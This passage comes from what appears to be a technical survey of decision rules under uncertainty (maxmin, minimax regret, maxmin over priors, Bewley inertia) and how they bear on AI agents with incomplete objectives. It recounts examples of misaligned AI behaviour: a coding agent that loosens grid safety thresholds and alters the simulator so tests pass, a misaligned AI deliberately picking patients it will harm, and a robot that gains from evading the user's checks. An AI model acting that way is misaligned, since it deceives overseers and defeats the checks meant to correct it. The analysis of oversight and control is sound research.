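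Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and called the rule ultrapessimistic when applied to plain payoffs. His most damaging objection was that a person following the rule may have to keep behaving as if completely ignorant, however much relevant experimentation they do.

In the re-ranking example, take $W=2$ and suppose that a free trial reports whether the agent would do more good than harm and is right 99 times in 100, whatever $w$ is. Acting only after a good report has a worst expected value of −0.01, because if $w=-2$, the trial gives a false good report once in 100 times, and acting then has a value of −1. Ignoring the trial and never acting has a worst value of 0, so maxmin recommends that instead. Making the trial right 999,999 times in a million would not change this, because a fallible trial never rules out any value of $w$.

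Savage's remedy was minimax regret, under which the agent in the example uses the evidence from the trial. Following the trial has a largest regret of 0.03, from missing a gain of 3 once in 100 times. Without the trial, the agent could not get its largest regret below 0.75.

*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012) proposes minimax regret for cases where utility functions are only partly known, as Regan and Boutilier do. Hyafil and Boutilier warn that computing it directly is often infeasible, especially when the agent makes a long series of decisions.

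### What each rule gives up

Minimax regret has its own odd feature. In the earlier choice between acting and switching off, acting gains 5 if the omitted attribute is robust and loses 3 if it is fragile, so an agent using minimax regret acts. The agent could then be given a third option, an expensive scheme to protect the attribute, which gains 6 if the attribute is fragile and loses 20 if it is robust.

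| | Robust | Fragile | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +5 | −3 | 9 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Protection scheme | −20 | +6 | 25 |

The agent now switches off. Adding the protection scheme reversed its choice between the other two options, even though the scheme is by far the worst of the three. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change how a person ranks the existing ones.

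The mathematician John Milnor (1951) compared this principle with several others in *Games Against Nature*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, by asking which axioms each one satisfies. The table gives four of his conditions in plain words. Its last column shows the oldest of the rules, associated with Laplace, which treats every possibility as equally likely and picks the option with the best average.

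| Condition | Maxmin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new option leaves the ranking of the old ones alone | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Adding a constant to every payoff in one state changes nothing | no | no | yes | yes |
| Listing the same state twice changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A coin flip between two equally good options is no worse than either | yes | no | yes | yes |

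Every column has a "no", and no rule could satisfy all of Milnor's axioms because the full list is inconsistent. Hurwicz gave axioms for his own rule before Milnor's paper appeared and credited them to a discussion paper by the statistician Herman Chernoff, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020).

Assigning equal chances works badly for unforeseen attributes, because the result depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. A designer who lists "lava" and "acid" separately gives danger more weight than one who lists "hazardous ground" once. Under minimax regret, an agent that can think of more options may become more or less cautious because of plans it would never carry out. A defender of the rule can reply that missing a chance to protect the attribute is a real loss, and that a person who could have had a better outcome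 has more to regret. That is a fair reply about people, but it is less reassuring to a designer who has to predict what the agent will do after an upgrade.

Maxmin fails the condition in the second row because the zero point of the payoffs is arbitrary, and measuring gains from a fixed baseline solves this problem. Maxmin over these gains passes all four conditions in the table. But applying the rule requires knowing which option is the baseline, and the payoffs alone don't determine that. Milnor's axioms rule out giving one option this special role, because they require that the ranking not depend on how the options are labelled. So axioms can't justify maxmin over gains until someone has justified the baseline on other grounds.

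### Pessimism about probabilities

Wald's rule suits someone with no information about the probabilities, but a designer usually has some. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where numerical probabilities are available, from uncertainty, where they are not. Ellsberg takes up that distinction in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, and his best-known example combines risk and uncertainty.

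An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather have a \$100 bet on red than one on black. Offered a bet on "red or yellow" or one on "black or yellow", they prefer the second. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that red is likelier than black and the second implies the reverse. *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms* notes that minimax, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret don't fit the pattern either. All three rules treat the four bets as equal, because each bet can pay \$100 or nothing and can leave a regret of \$100. None of the rules uses the one known proportion, that a third of the balls are red.

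Maxmin over priors, which ranks bets by their worst expected payoff, accounts for both common choices in Ellsberg's three-color problem. The chance of red is 1/3, and the chance of black lies somewhere from 0 to 2/3. With a \$100 prize, the worst expected payoff is about \$33 for red and nothing for black, so red ranks higher. For the other pair, it is about \$33 for "red or yellow" and \$67 for "black or yellow", so "black or yellow" ranks higher.

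Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave this rule its axioms. A person who satisfies them ranks each option $f$ by

$$J(f)=\min_{P\in C}\int u(f)\,dP$$

where $u$ is the person's utility and $C$ a set of priors. Along with the usual conditions, such as transitivity and completeness, Gilboa and Schmeidler assume two less familiar ones. The first is uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good. Half a bet on black plus half a bet on yellow shows the appeal, because the mixture has a sure one-in-three chance of winning, whatever the proportions in the urn. The second, certainty-independence, is that mixing two options with the same guaranteed payoff never changes which is better. Ordinary expected utility requires this for mixtures with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require it only for guaranteed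 payoffs, which can't serve as a hedge.

In their theorem, the person's preferences uniquely determine the set $C$, which need not contain every conceivable prior. A person who is willing to act when $W$ is 10 but not when it is 30 has an $\varepsilon$ between 1/30 and 1/10. Two people with the same information can have different sets because one is more cautious. Wald's rule is the extreme case, in which $C$ contains every prior.

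This changes how to read the proofs that maxmin switches the agent off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's user, for example, treats every path on which the proxy rises as possible and gives no path less weight than another. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow a user to do this but don't require it.

Evidence also regains its value. Suppose the best guess is that $w$ is exactly 0, with $W=100$. Without a trial, the agent acts only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1 percent. With the 99-percent trial to follow, it loses only 0.99 on the doubtful share under the worst prior, so following the trial is better than doing nothing for any $\varepsilon$ below 50 percent.

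A designer can't use the theorem to choose the set. Nehring (2016) cautions that a representation theorem redescribes a class of behaviours in convenient mathematics but does not explain them, and uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's model as an example. If the set expresses how cautious someone wants to be, then using the theorem to decide how cautious to be is circular. And an agent that does not yet exist has made no choices from which to infer the set.

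### Staying put

Gilboa and Schmeidler assume that the chooser can always rank two options. Truman Bewley dropped that assumption in *Knightian Decision Theory*, which began to circulate in 1986. His chooser also has a set of priors, but prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every prior. Many pairs of options are therefore incomparable. To specify what people do in such cases, Bewley added an inertia assumption, which states that they keep to the status quo unless they prefer something else.

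Together, these mean that a person leaves the status quo only if the change is a gain under every prior, which is effectively maxmin over gains from a baseline. In Bewley's theory, however, the person stays put because they have no preference strong enough to move them, not because they fear the worst. This inertia can keep an agent running as easily as it can keep one switched off, depending on which is the status quo.

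In the re-ranking example, suppose the priors allow the average of $w$ to be anything from −2 to 2, and the agent is already re-ranking at half strength. Increasing the strength would lower expected value if the average is −2, and reducing it would lower expected value if the average is 2, so Bewley's rule keeps it at one half. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule reduces it to zero, which has the highest worst-case expected value. If the agent had started at zero, both rules would have kept it there.

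Economists have found similar inaction in financial markets. Someone with ordinary probabilities will buy an asset below a certain price and sell it above that price. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang showed in 1992 that an uncertainty-averse investor who does not yet hold the asset may do neither over a range of prices. Suppose the asset pays 1 if some event happens, and the chance of this lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The investor buys below 0.4, because the purchase then makes money on average even at the lowest chance. They sell short (promising to pay out if the event happens) above 0.6. Between those prices, each trade loses money on average at some chance in that range, so the investor stays out.

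This result doesn't require a preference for the status quo. Holding nothing is attractive because it is the only position whose value doesn't depend on the unknown chance. The two theories differ again for an investor who already owns the asset. At a price of 0.5, a maxmin investor sells, since 0.5 is more than the asset's worst expected value of 0.4. Bewley's investor keeps the asset, since selling would be a mistake if the chance were 0.6.

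For a company with a recommender in service, "inaction" could mean either moving to a safe position or keeping the present one. Dow and Werlang's investor moves to a position with no exposure. A company can rarely do that, because an omitted attribute may keep changing after the company switches the recommender off.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, apply incomplete preferences to AI assistants. Their robot suggests a change from the status quo and can make the change at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who can allow the change or switch the robot off. The human may care about several things that she can't reduce to one scale. The robot then ranks one option above another only if the first dominates, meaning it is better on each of the human's utility functions. If no option dominates,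 the robot takes no action.

Deferring to the human is never dominated if she judges without error and the robot is unsure what she wants, but it is always dominated if she makes mistakes and the robot is certain of her utilities. Benavoli and colleagues use this result to criticise how developers collect preference data. Annotators usually have to pick one of two answers even when they find them incomparable. An annotator forced to choose may weigh her values differently each time and so contradict herself. A robot trained on her choices will infer that she makes mistakes, and if it is also certain of its estimate of her utilities, it has no reason to consult her.

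Deferring to the human can avoid inaction if she knows that the change is an improvement. But Benavoli and colleagues also assume that she keeps the status quo if she does not find the change better. So when the doubt comes from a real conflict among her values, rather than from the robot's ignorance of them, asking her still results in Bewley's inertia.

### When the worst case should decide

The arguments so far have mostly been about coherence, but the best-known objection to maxmin is about its practical consequences. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, with a small chance of dying in a crash. Maxmin picks the New York job, however unlikely the crash and however good the Chicago job. Someone who followed the rule consistently could not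 cross a street or drive over a bridge.

Harsanyi concluded that a rational person should use probabilities, their own if no others are available. Rules for machines can have the same problem. Benavoli and colleagues want an agent to rank instructions so that no amount of success at a lower level can make up for a violation at a higher one. They think this works for a shutdown instruction, because it is clear and people can prepare for its consequences. But they note that if "do not kill" ranks highest, a strict reading might stop a robot from driving to get coffee, since driving always carries some chance of killing someone.

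Harsanyi's article criticized the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maxmin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue about how people would choose the basic rules of their society. Rawls agreed that the rule is unsuitable for most choices under uncertainty, and he had not recommended it for job offers. He named three features of a situation that make it plausible: the chooser has no probabilities worth trusting, they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option secures, and the other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

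Harsanyi's New Yorker fails at least the first two tests, because airlines publish accident statistics and the better job matters a great deal to the New Yorker. The re-ranking example at $W=2$ fails the third, because it can lose at most one unit of value. The robot in inverse reward design, which encounters lava that its engineer never considered, does well on all three. It doesn't know how likely damage is, the shortcut saves only a little time, and falling in would destroy it.

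Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), used Rawls's conditions to defend precaution in environmental policy. He added a requirement that the outcomes considered be realistic in some suitable sense, because otherwise one can always imagine a catastrophe that would justify forbidding any action, including the precaution itself. This requirement is relevant to the proof that maxmin switches the robot off at once, because the proof assumes a robot willing to wreck one attribute for a vanishingly small gain in another. Whether that assumption is realistic depends on the robot, and evidence about similar systems could settle the question better than any axiom.

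A critic might accept these conditions as a description of when caution is sensible but ask who checks them. Omitted attributes make checking hard, because a user who doesn't know which attribute is missing can't easily judge whether they could accept its loss. Harsanyi's alternative isn't safe either. Anyone who gives $w$ an average of zero acts at full strength for every $W$, even if the possible loss is 999 and the average is only a guess. The conditions at least direct attention to the right facts: how large the loss could be, how much the user would miss the gain, and how credible the threat is.

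### Letting evidence set the caution

All these rules fix the degree of caution in advance. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets it depend on how well the chooser's models have done. The chooser has several models of how actions lead to outcomes, updates their probabilities in the standard way, and also worries that all of them are wrong. The value of an action $a$ is

$$\int \min_{p}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{p}[u(a,y)]+\frac{1}{\lambda}R(p\,\|\,q_a)\Big)\,d\mu(q)$$

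Here $y$ is the outcome, $q_a$ is what model $q$ predicts for the action, and $\mu$ gives the current probabilities of the models. For each model, an imagined adversary may replace the prediction with a worse one, $p$. The adversary incurs a penalty that grows with the distance between $p$ and $q_a$, measured by the relative entropy $R$. The penalty is heavy when $\lambda$ is small, so the chooser trusts the models, and light when $\lambda$ is large, which brings the rule close to maxmin.

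Lanzani sets $\lambda$ in proportion to the models' average misfit with the data. A repeated bet shows why this is useful. A coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. In each round, the chooser can bet on heads or tails, winning or losing 1, or stay out for 0. They have two models, one in which the chance of heads is 90 percent and one in which it is 40 percent. The second is closer to the truth, so an ordinary Bayesian becomes convinced of it, bets on tails forever and loses 0.2 per round on average.

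Under Lanzani's rule, caution ends in inaction only if the model keeps failing. It does here, so the misfit persists and so does the chooser's concern. If $\lambda$ is the misfit divided by a constant $c$, the formula implies that the chooser ends up staying out whenever $c$ is below 0.2. If the coin had really landed heads 40 percent of the time, the misfit would have shrunk to zero, and the same chooser would have bet on tails and won.

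The chooser's behaviour depends heavily on how strictly they judge the models. Lanzani proves that when the models are wrong, a chooser who is too lenient ends up trusting the closest one, as the Bayesian above does. One who treats every small misfit as a serious failure ends up using maxmin over every distribution that the models don't completely rule out. The proportional rule lies between these extremes, but behaviour under it may not settle down. The chooser can alternate between a cautious action whose results the models fit well, which restores confidence in them, and a bolder action whose results they fit poorly.

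This may answer Savage's complaint about evidence, but only if the outcomes that matter are observed. If community well-being goes unmeasured, a recommender's models may predict revenue and clicks perfectly while well-being collapses. The misfit would be zero, and the concern would fade when it was most needed. Lanzani's guarantee of good long-run results also excludes problems in which the chooser has to try an action to learn about it, so it doesn't cover an agent that is kept switched off until someone has evidence about it.

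### Limiting what a hostile agent could use

The designer can also change the worst case itself. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who can let an AI system decide which patients receive a treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient benefits and −1 if the patient is harmed, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows what share $p$ of a group would benefit but not which patients they are. An aligned AI picks the patients who would benefit, but a misaligned one deliberately picks those who would be harmed, so the designer may actually face Wald's hostile opponent.

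The designer fixes how many patients the AI may treat and weighs the best and worst cases as Hurwicz proposed, with a weight $\eta$ on the worst. If the AI may use any information, whatever helps an aligned system find the right patients helps a misaligned one equally to find the wrong ones. The possible loss then equals the possible gain, so the designer uses the AI only if $\eta$ is below one half. The re-ranking example approaches the same threshold as $W$ grows, because the revenue matters less and the gain and loss become nearly equal.

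Restricting the AI's information can make it worth using. Suppose 4/9 of a group of patients would benefit from treatment, and the designer puts weight $\eta=5/8$ on the worst case. If the AI has unrestricted information and treats 4/9 of the group, the best case is worth 4/9 and the worst −4/9, for a weighted average of −1/9. No other treatment rate makes the AI worth using. Suppose instead that the designer gives the AI only data that can never single out patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting, and lets it treat one sixth of the group. An aligned AI still gains 1/6, because it can identify patients who are sure to benefit. A misaligned one does no worse than −1/18, since at least a third of the patients it treats benefit anyway. The weighted average rises to 1/36, so using the AI is better than not using it.

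The restriction is deliberately lopsided. Where treatment usually fails, Fudenberg and Liang advise letting the AI find clear successes while limiting its ability to find clear failures. Where treatment usually works, they advise the reverse. They also advise relying on the AI first in groups where about half the patients would benefit. In their example with three age groups, 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 of patients would benefit, and their formulas imply that the designer stops relying on the AI when $\eta$ reaches about 0.9, 0.71 and 0.56 respectively, so a fairly pessimistic designer can still use it for some patients.

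At $\eta=1$, which is maxmin, the designer never relies on the AI but can still act without it. In the group where 7/10 would benefit, the designer treats everybody and gets 0.4 per patient on average. The rule gives up the chance to spare the other 3/10 the treatment, which is a much smaller loss than leaving the whole group untreated.

In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI is either fully aligned with the designer or fully opposed, and they leave partial alignment to later work. Their designer also knows the most harm one bad decision can do, since the loss from any one patient is at most 1, and can choose how much to limit the informativeness of the data. When an attribute is omitted, there may be no known limit on the harm, and restricting the agent's information protects the attribute only if the agent needs that information to damage it.

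## Proofs of safe gain when the agent's harm or power is limited

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, maxmin switches the robot off because the user can't rule out a robot that ruins an omitted attribute for almost nothing. Their paper gives three ways to rule that robot out and proves that the user can gain under each. The proofs keep the compactness condition and also assume diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of an attribute is worth no more than the one before it and uses at least as many resources.

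### Freezing the omitted attributes

The simplest remedy is to forbid the robot to change any omitted attribute. The user builds the robot's proxy by taking their true utility function and fixing each omitted attribute at its present value. The proxy then equals true utility in every state the robot is allowed to reach, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for the user (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Proposition 2).

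The user's gain depends on whether there are spare resources. If the recommender starts at (3, 3, 6, 6) for revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being, the squares add up to 90, so 10 of the 100 units are free. With diversity and well-being fixed at 6, the robot can raise revenue and quality to about 3.74 each, a total gain of about 1.5. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the squares already add up to 100. Diversity and well-being use 98 units, and no other way of dividing the remaining 2 between revenue and quality gives a higher total. The user therefore gains nothing, although (5, 5, 5, 5) also uses 100 units and is worth 4 more.

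Freezing therefore makes it safe for the agent to act, but the agent can still end up doing nothing. Once the budget is spent, improving one attribute requires giving up some of another, and freezing rules out any trade between a proxy attribute and an omitted one.

It is also hard to carry out, because the robot has to leave alone many things that nobody has told it about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult. Some researchers instead penalize any change to the world, but a penalty that broad also discourages changes the user wants. In the model, attributes change only when the robot acts, so holding an attribute constant is the same as leaving it alone. Outside the model, community well-being changes for many reasons, and a robot told to hold it constant would have to work against changes that other people had made.

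### An agent that wastes nothing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's next remedy lets the robot trade one attribute for another but rules out unnecessary changes. They call a state efficiently reachable if no other feasible state gives at least as high a proxy value with no larger change in any attribute and a smaller change in at least one. An efficient robot may cut diversity to raise revenue, but only by as much as the extra revenue requires.

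Whether such a trade helps the user depends on sensitivity, or utility gained per unit of resources:

$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i=\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

In the recommender example, increasing attribute $i$ adds utility at a rate of 1 and uses resources at a rate of $2s_i$, so the sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the sensitivities are 1/2, 1/2, 1/14 and 1/14. A small amount of resources therefore adds seven times as much utility when used for revenue or quality as for diversity or well-being.

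Suppose the user can put $J$ attributes in the proxy and picks the $J$ most sensitive, each strictly more sensitive than any attribute left out. Theorem 3 then guarantees that there is a region around the present state in which every efficiently reachable state with a higher proxy value also has a higher true utility.

In the proof, the robot shifts resources from an omitted attribute to a proxy attribute where they are worth more, so the user's net gain grows in proportion to the distance the robot moves. The sensitivities change as the robot moves, and the resulting error grows with the square of the distance. The gain is therefore larger than the error for a small enough move.

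A proxy of revenue and quality is therefore safe at the starting point (1, 1, 7, 7). If the robot raises these two together and lowers the other two equally, the proxy stays safe until the attributes reach (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities equal 1/10.

The robot could instead cut only diversity and leave well-being alone, which would bring the attributes to about (4.12, 4.12, 4.12, 7), with a utility of 19.4. Revenue, quality and diversity would then be equally sensitive, so a proxy that can include only two of them must omit one that matters just as much. Theorem 3 would no longer guarantee an improvement, although moving resources out of well-being would still raise utility. In general, the guarantee lasts until the $J+1$ most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

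The user may also have to change the proxy partway through. If the robot raises only revenue, at diversity's expense, it reaches (5, 1, 5, 7). Revenue is then no more sensitive than diversity, so the user has to drop revenue from the proxy and leave only quality.

### How fast the user must react

The region in Theorem 3 is limited, so the user has to check on the robot before it leaves. If the robot's speed is below $\varepsilon$ and the user checks every $\delta$ units of time, the robot moves less than $\varepsilon\delta$ between checks. By Proposition 4, utility is sure to rise if every state within that distance lies inside the region.

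Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give no figures for this, but some can be calculated from the recommender example. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), an efficient robot that has raised its proxy leaves the user better off as long as it has moved less than about 8.5 units in a straight line. The nearest state that is no improvement is (7, 1, 1, 7), where revenue and diversity have swapped values and utility is again 16. If the robot can move 12 units between checks, it can trade all the diversity for revenue, which lowers the user's utility to 15.1.

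The safe distance shrinks as the attributes even out. It is about 2.6 at (4, 4, 5.83, 5.83) and 0.3 at (4.9, 4.9, 5.1, 5.1). With daily checks and a robot that moves at most one unit a day, the guarantee holds along the even route until about (4.63, 4.63, 5.34, 5.34). Utility there is 19.95, so a cautious user who stops there gives up very little utility.

The theorem guarantees that utility rises, but not by how much. A slow enough robot adds almost no utility by any given date, so its worst case is only slightly better than staying off, but that is enough that maxmin no longer favors staying off.

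### Freezing with regular updates

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then combine the two ideas. At each check, the user gives the robot a proxy containing the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps all the others unchanged. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), this takes two steps.

| | State | Sensitivities | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 7, 7 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/14, 1/14 | 16 |
| After trading diversity for revenue | 5, 1, 5, 7 | 1/10, 1/2, 1/10, 1/14 | 18 |
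| After trading well-being for quality | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1/10, 1/10, 1/10, 1/10 | 20 |

By Proposition 5, this procedure always converges to the best feasible outcome. Utility never falls, so it settles at some level. It can't settle while the sensitivities of two attributes differ, because a proxy with those two attributes would raise utility further, and it can't settle while resources remain unused. With diminishing returns, a state with equal sensitivities and no unused resources is the best feasible one.

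While the freeze holds, each step seems safe without any other assumption, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the result as needing the assumptions of both earlier remedies. Both attributes that change are in the proxy, so the robot can't run down an omitted one, and it can't overshoot because the proxy equals true utility. Slow checks would delay the best outcome but put nothing at risk.

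### What the user has to know

In the model, the user sees the whole state at every check, including the attributes they leave out of the proxy. To choose the proxy, they have to rank all the attributes by sensitivity. This requires less than writing down the full utility function, since an omitted attribute needs only a place in the ranking, but it is still difficult for something as hard to measure as community well-being.

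The model limits how many attributes the proxy can contain but not which ones. It therefore suits a designer who could measure any attribute but not all of them, rather than one who can measure only revenue and quality. At (7, 7, 1, 1) the two most sensitive attributes are diversity and well-being, and if neither can go into the proxy, an efficient robot can only make things worse by trading. The user should then switch it off, as maxmin recommends. Proposition 5 is even more demanding, because its second step puts well-being into the objective.

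Neither guarantee covers unforeseen attributes. Nobody can rank the sensitivity of an attribute they haven't thought of, and if it is more sensitive than the attributes in the proxy, the robot may sacrifice it for a net loss in utility.

The proofs also require the limits to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the robot must not interfere with the user's ability to change the proxy. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) sets out an argument that extreme pursuit of an imperfect goal ends in human extinction. One premise is that restrictions fail by default against a sufficiently powerful agent. The theorems are consistent with this premise because they assume that the robot keeps to its speed limit. But a robot capable of evading a check gains from doing so, because the user's next proxy will usually lower its score on the current one.

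### When a fixed objective ends in catastrophe

If restrictions on behaviour may fail, the designer can limit the agent's capabilities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows exactly how its environment responds and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The objective is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The designer sets it once, before the agent learns about the environment.

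They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Their typical example is an untrained neural network with random parameters. The primordial value is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows the environment perfectly but optimizes a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. They assume the primordial value is far lower than the contemporary value, close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between these two values.

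Their main theorem concerns how much the proxy must reveal about the true reward for performance to reach the threshold. It assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent of each other, and that what the designer wants is independent of what the agent can bring about. Then

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\,D\big(V^\dagger\,\|\,v\big)$$

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy $\hat r$ carries about the true reward $r^*$. On the right, $v$ is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. $D$ is the relative entropy between two coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $v$, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. $p$ measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has some chance of being reached by a capable agent aiming for it, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and $p$ is the highest of these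 chances.

The proxy is in effect a ranked list of outcomes, and the agent goes down the list until it finds one it can bring about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent has to go about a million entries down on average, so the designer must have made sure that roughly the first million are safe. Any unvetted entry is probably bad, because most outcomes are bad.

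Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass, which leaves the grid exposed to a catastrophic blackout. The designer could patch this flaw after noticing it, but there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

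They argue that the required information is prohibitive, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts only the bits needed to single out safe outcomes, which can be far fewer than a full description takes. To illustrate with invented figures, if the threshold is 0.5 and $v=0.001$, $D$ is about 4 bits. Even if $p$ is one in a billion, the bound is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. The bound would reach billions of terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare or $p$ were far smaller.

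The bound also depends on the independence assumption, under which learning about one outcome gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same reward. A similar bound holds, with $p$ now measuring how attainable a group is. They argue that this doesn't help much, because a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome if its outcomes are attainable only together. That is the least favourable case, however. A group as broad as "the grid keeps running" may be within reach in most environments, and then the bound is only a few bits. The theorem is therefore a much more serious warning for a designer whose wishes depend on fine detail than for one who cares about a few broad features of the world.

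### Why random behaviour is safe

Under these conditions, the designer does better with a random policy than with a very capable agent. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and stays on the ground. A coding agent that takes random actions would struggle to get one code change accepted, let alone cause a national blackout. Steering the world into one of its many bad states takes as much competence as steering it into a good one, and a random policy lacks the knowledge and persistence to do either.

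The model assumes this safety rather than deriving it. In the simplest version, each policy is safe with one probability and each outcome with a lower one, and the gap between the two is assumed. The assumption is reasonable for a robot on a laboratory floor, but a system with direct control of circuit breakers could do serious damage by acting at random. The claim therefore depends on how many safeguards lie between the agent's actions and the world. The contemporary value is also an average, so a maxmin user would still want to know the worst that random actions could do.

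For a user who accepts the assumption, an agent that does nothing useful is a tolerable fallback, much like switching the robot off in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The remaining question is whether any agent between useless and supremely capable does better.

### A limit that leaves some value

Marklund and colleagues prove that it can, and call the result Goldilocks' Law. They start from $P_0$, an even mix of the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment. The agent then chooses a new mix $P$ to maximize

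$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{proxy reward}]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

The second term penalizes moving away from the starting mix, and $\lambda$ is the optimization pressure. At $\lambda=0$ the agent keeps the starting mix, and as $\lambda$ grows it gets closer to maximizing the proxy alone. The solution multiplies each policy's starting share by $e^{\lambda\times\text{proxy reward}}$ and rescales.

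Goldilocks' Law holds for any limit on how many bits the designer can convey, as long as the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. Some proxy within the limit, combined with some positive $\lambda$, then gives an expected true reward higher than the contemporary value.

A small invented example shows the pattern. Half of the starting policies have a true value of 0 and a proxy score of 0. Another 49 percent have 0.5 on both. The remaining 1 percent exploit a flaw, with a proxy score of 1 and a true value of −1. With no pressure ($\lambda=0$), the average true value is 0.235. It rises to about 0.31 at $\lambda=2.5$, returns to 0.235 at about $\lambda=4.5$, and falls to −0.63 at $\lambda=10$.

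If the flawed policies instead make up 10 percent of the mix and the worthless ones 41 percent, any pressure lowers the average true value, so the best $\lambda$ is zero. This doesn't contradict Goldilocks' Law, which is only the claim that some suitable proxy exists.

The proxy in the proof is a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. The noise is independent of what the designer wants, so on average it favours good and bad policies equally, and slight optimisation of the proxy makes good policies more likely. Leaving out an attribute produces a different kind of error. If a recommender's proxy ignores well-being, its error is exactly what well-being contributes to the true reward, and if revenue and well-being compete, that error consistently favours policies that harm well-being.

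The gain in Goldilocks' Law is also an average over possible environments, true rewards and noise. In a particular case the noise may favour a terrible policy, so the theorem gives a maxmin user no reason to raise the pressure above zero. Cross and colleagues likewise recommend limiting optimization pressure, arguing that people who discover a mistake in a system's values could redirect it more easily if it doesn't maximize. Their theorems concern unlimited power, so they can't be used to determine how much optimization pressure is too much.

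### Finding the limit

It is hard to stop when true utility begins to fall, because usually nobody is watching the omitted attributes. In practice, developers keep a trained model close to the model they started from, or end training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both as ways of limiting what the agent learns about its environment, but they give no formula for how much to limit it.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule. It treats each policy as a point in space, with one coordinate for how often the policy takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's value depends on how far it lies in that direction. To use the rule, the designer must also supply a correct upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the true reward and the proxy.

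Suppose the agent's next move makes an angle $\phi$ with the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of $\phi+\theta$ to the move. The move raises every possible true reward only if this angle is below 90 degrees, or equivalently if $\cos\phi > \sin\theta$. The value of $\cos\phi$ is the proxy gain per unit of movement divided by the largest gain a unit could bring. The agent therefore stops once this ratio drops below $\sin\theta$. If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, it stops when a unit of movement brings less than half the largest possible proxy gain.

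If $\theta$ is below 90 degrees, an agent that starts with room to move straight along the proxy's direction can always do so safely, so even a user who plans for the worst case can allow that move. The risk begins when the agent reaches the edge of the feasible region and has to turn.

Karwowski and colleagues prove their result for decision processes with finitely many states and actions, but the same geometry applies to the recommender, whose true utility is the unweighted sum of all four attributes. The proxy counts only revenue and quality, so the angle between the proxy and true directions is 45 degrees. The table shows where the rule stops a robot that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and takes the steepest route, for each angle the designer might assume.

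| Assumed angle | State at the stop | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 82° or more | 1, 1, 7, 7 | 16 |
| 60° | 3.5, 3.5, 6.1, 6.1 | 19.3 |
| 45° | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| 30° | 6.1, 6.1, 3.5, 3.5 | 19.3 |
| 5° | 7.0, 7.0, 0.6, 0.6 | 15.3 |

With the correct angle, the robot stops exactly at the best state, because the true objective in this example happens to be the least favourable one that the bound allows. If the designer assumes too large an angle, the gain is smaller, and at 82 degrees or more the robot never starts. The guarantee no longer holds if the assumed angle is too small, and a designer who assumes 5 degrees ends up worse off than at the start.

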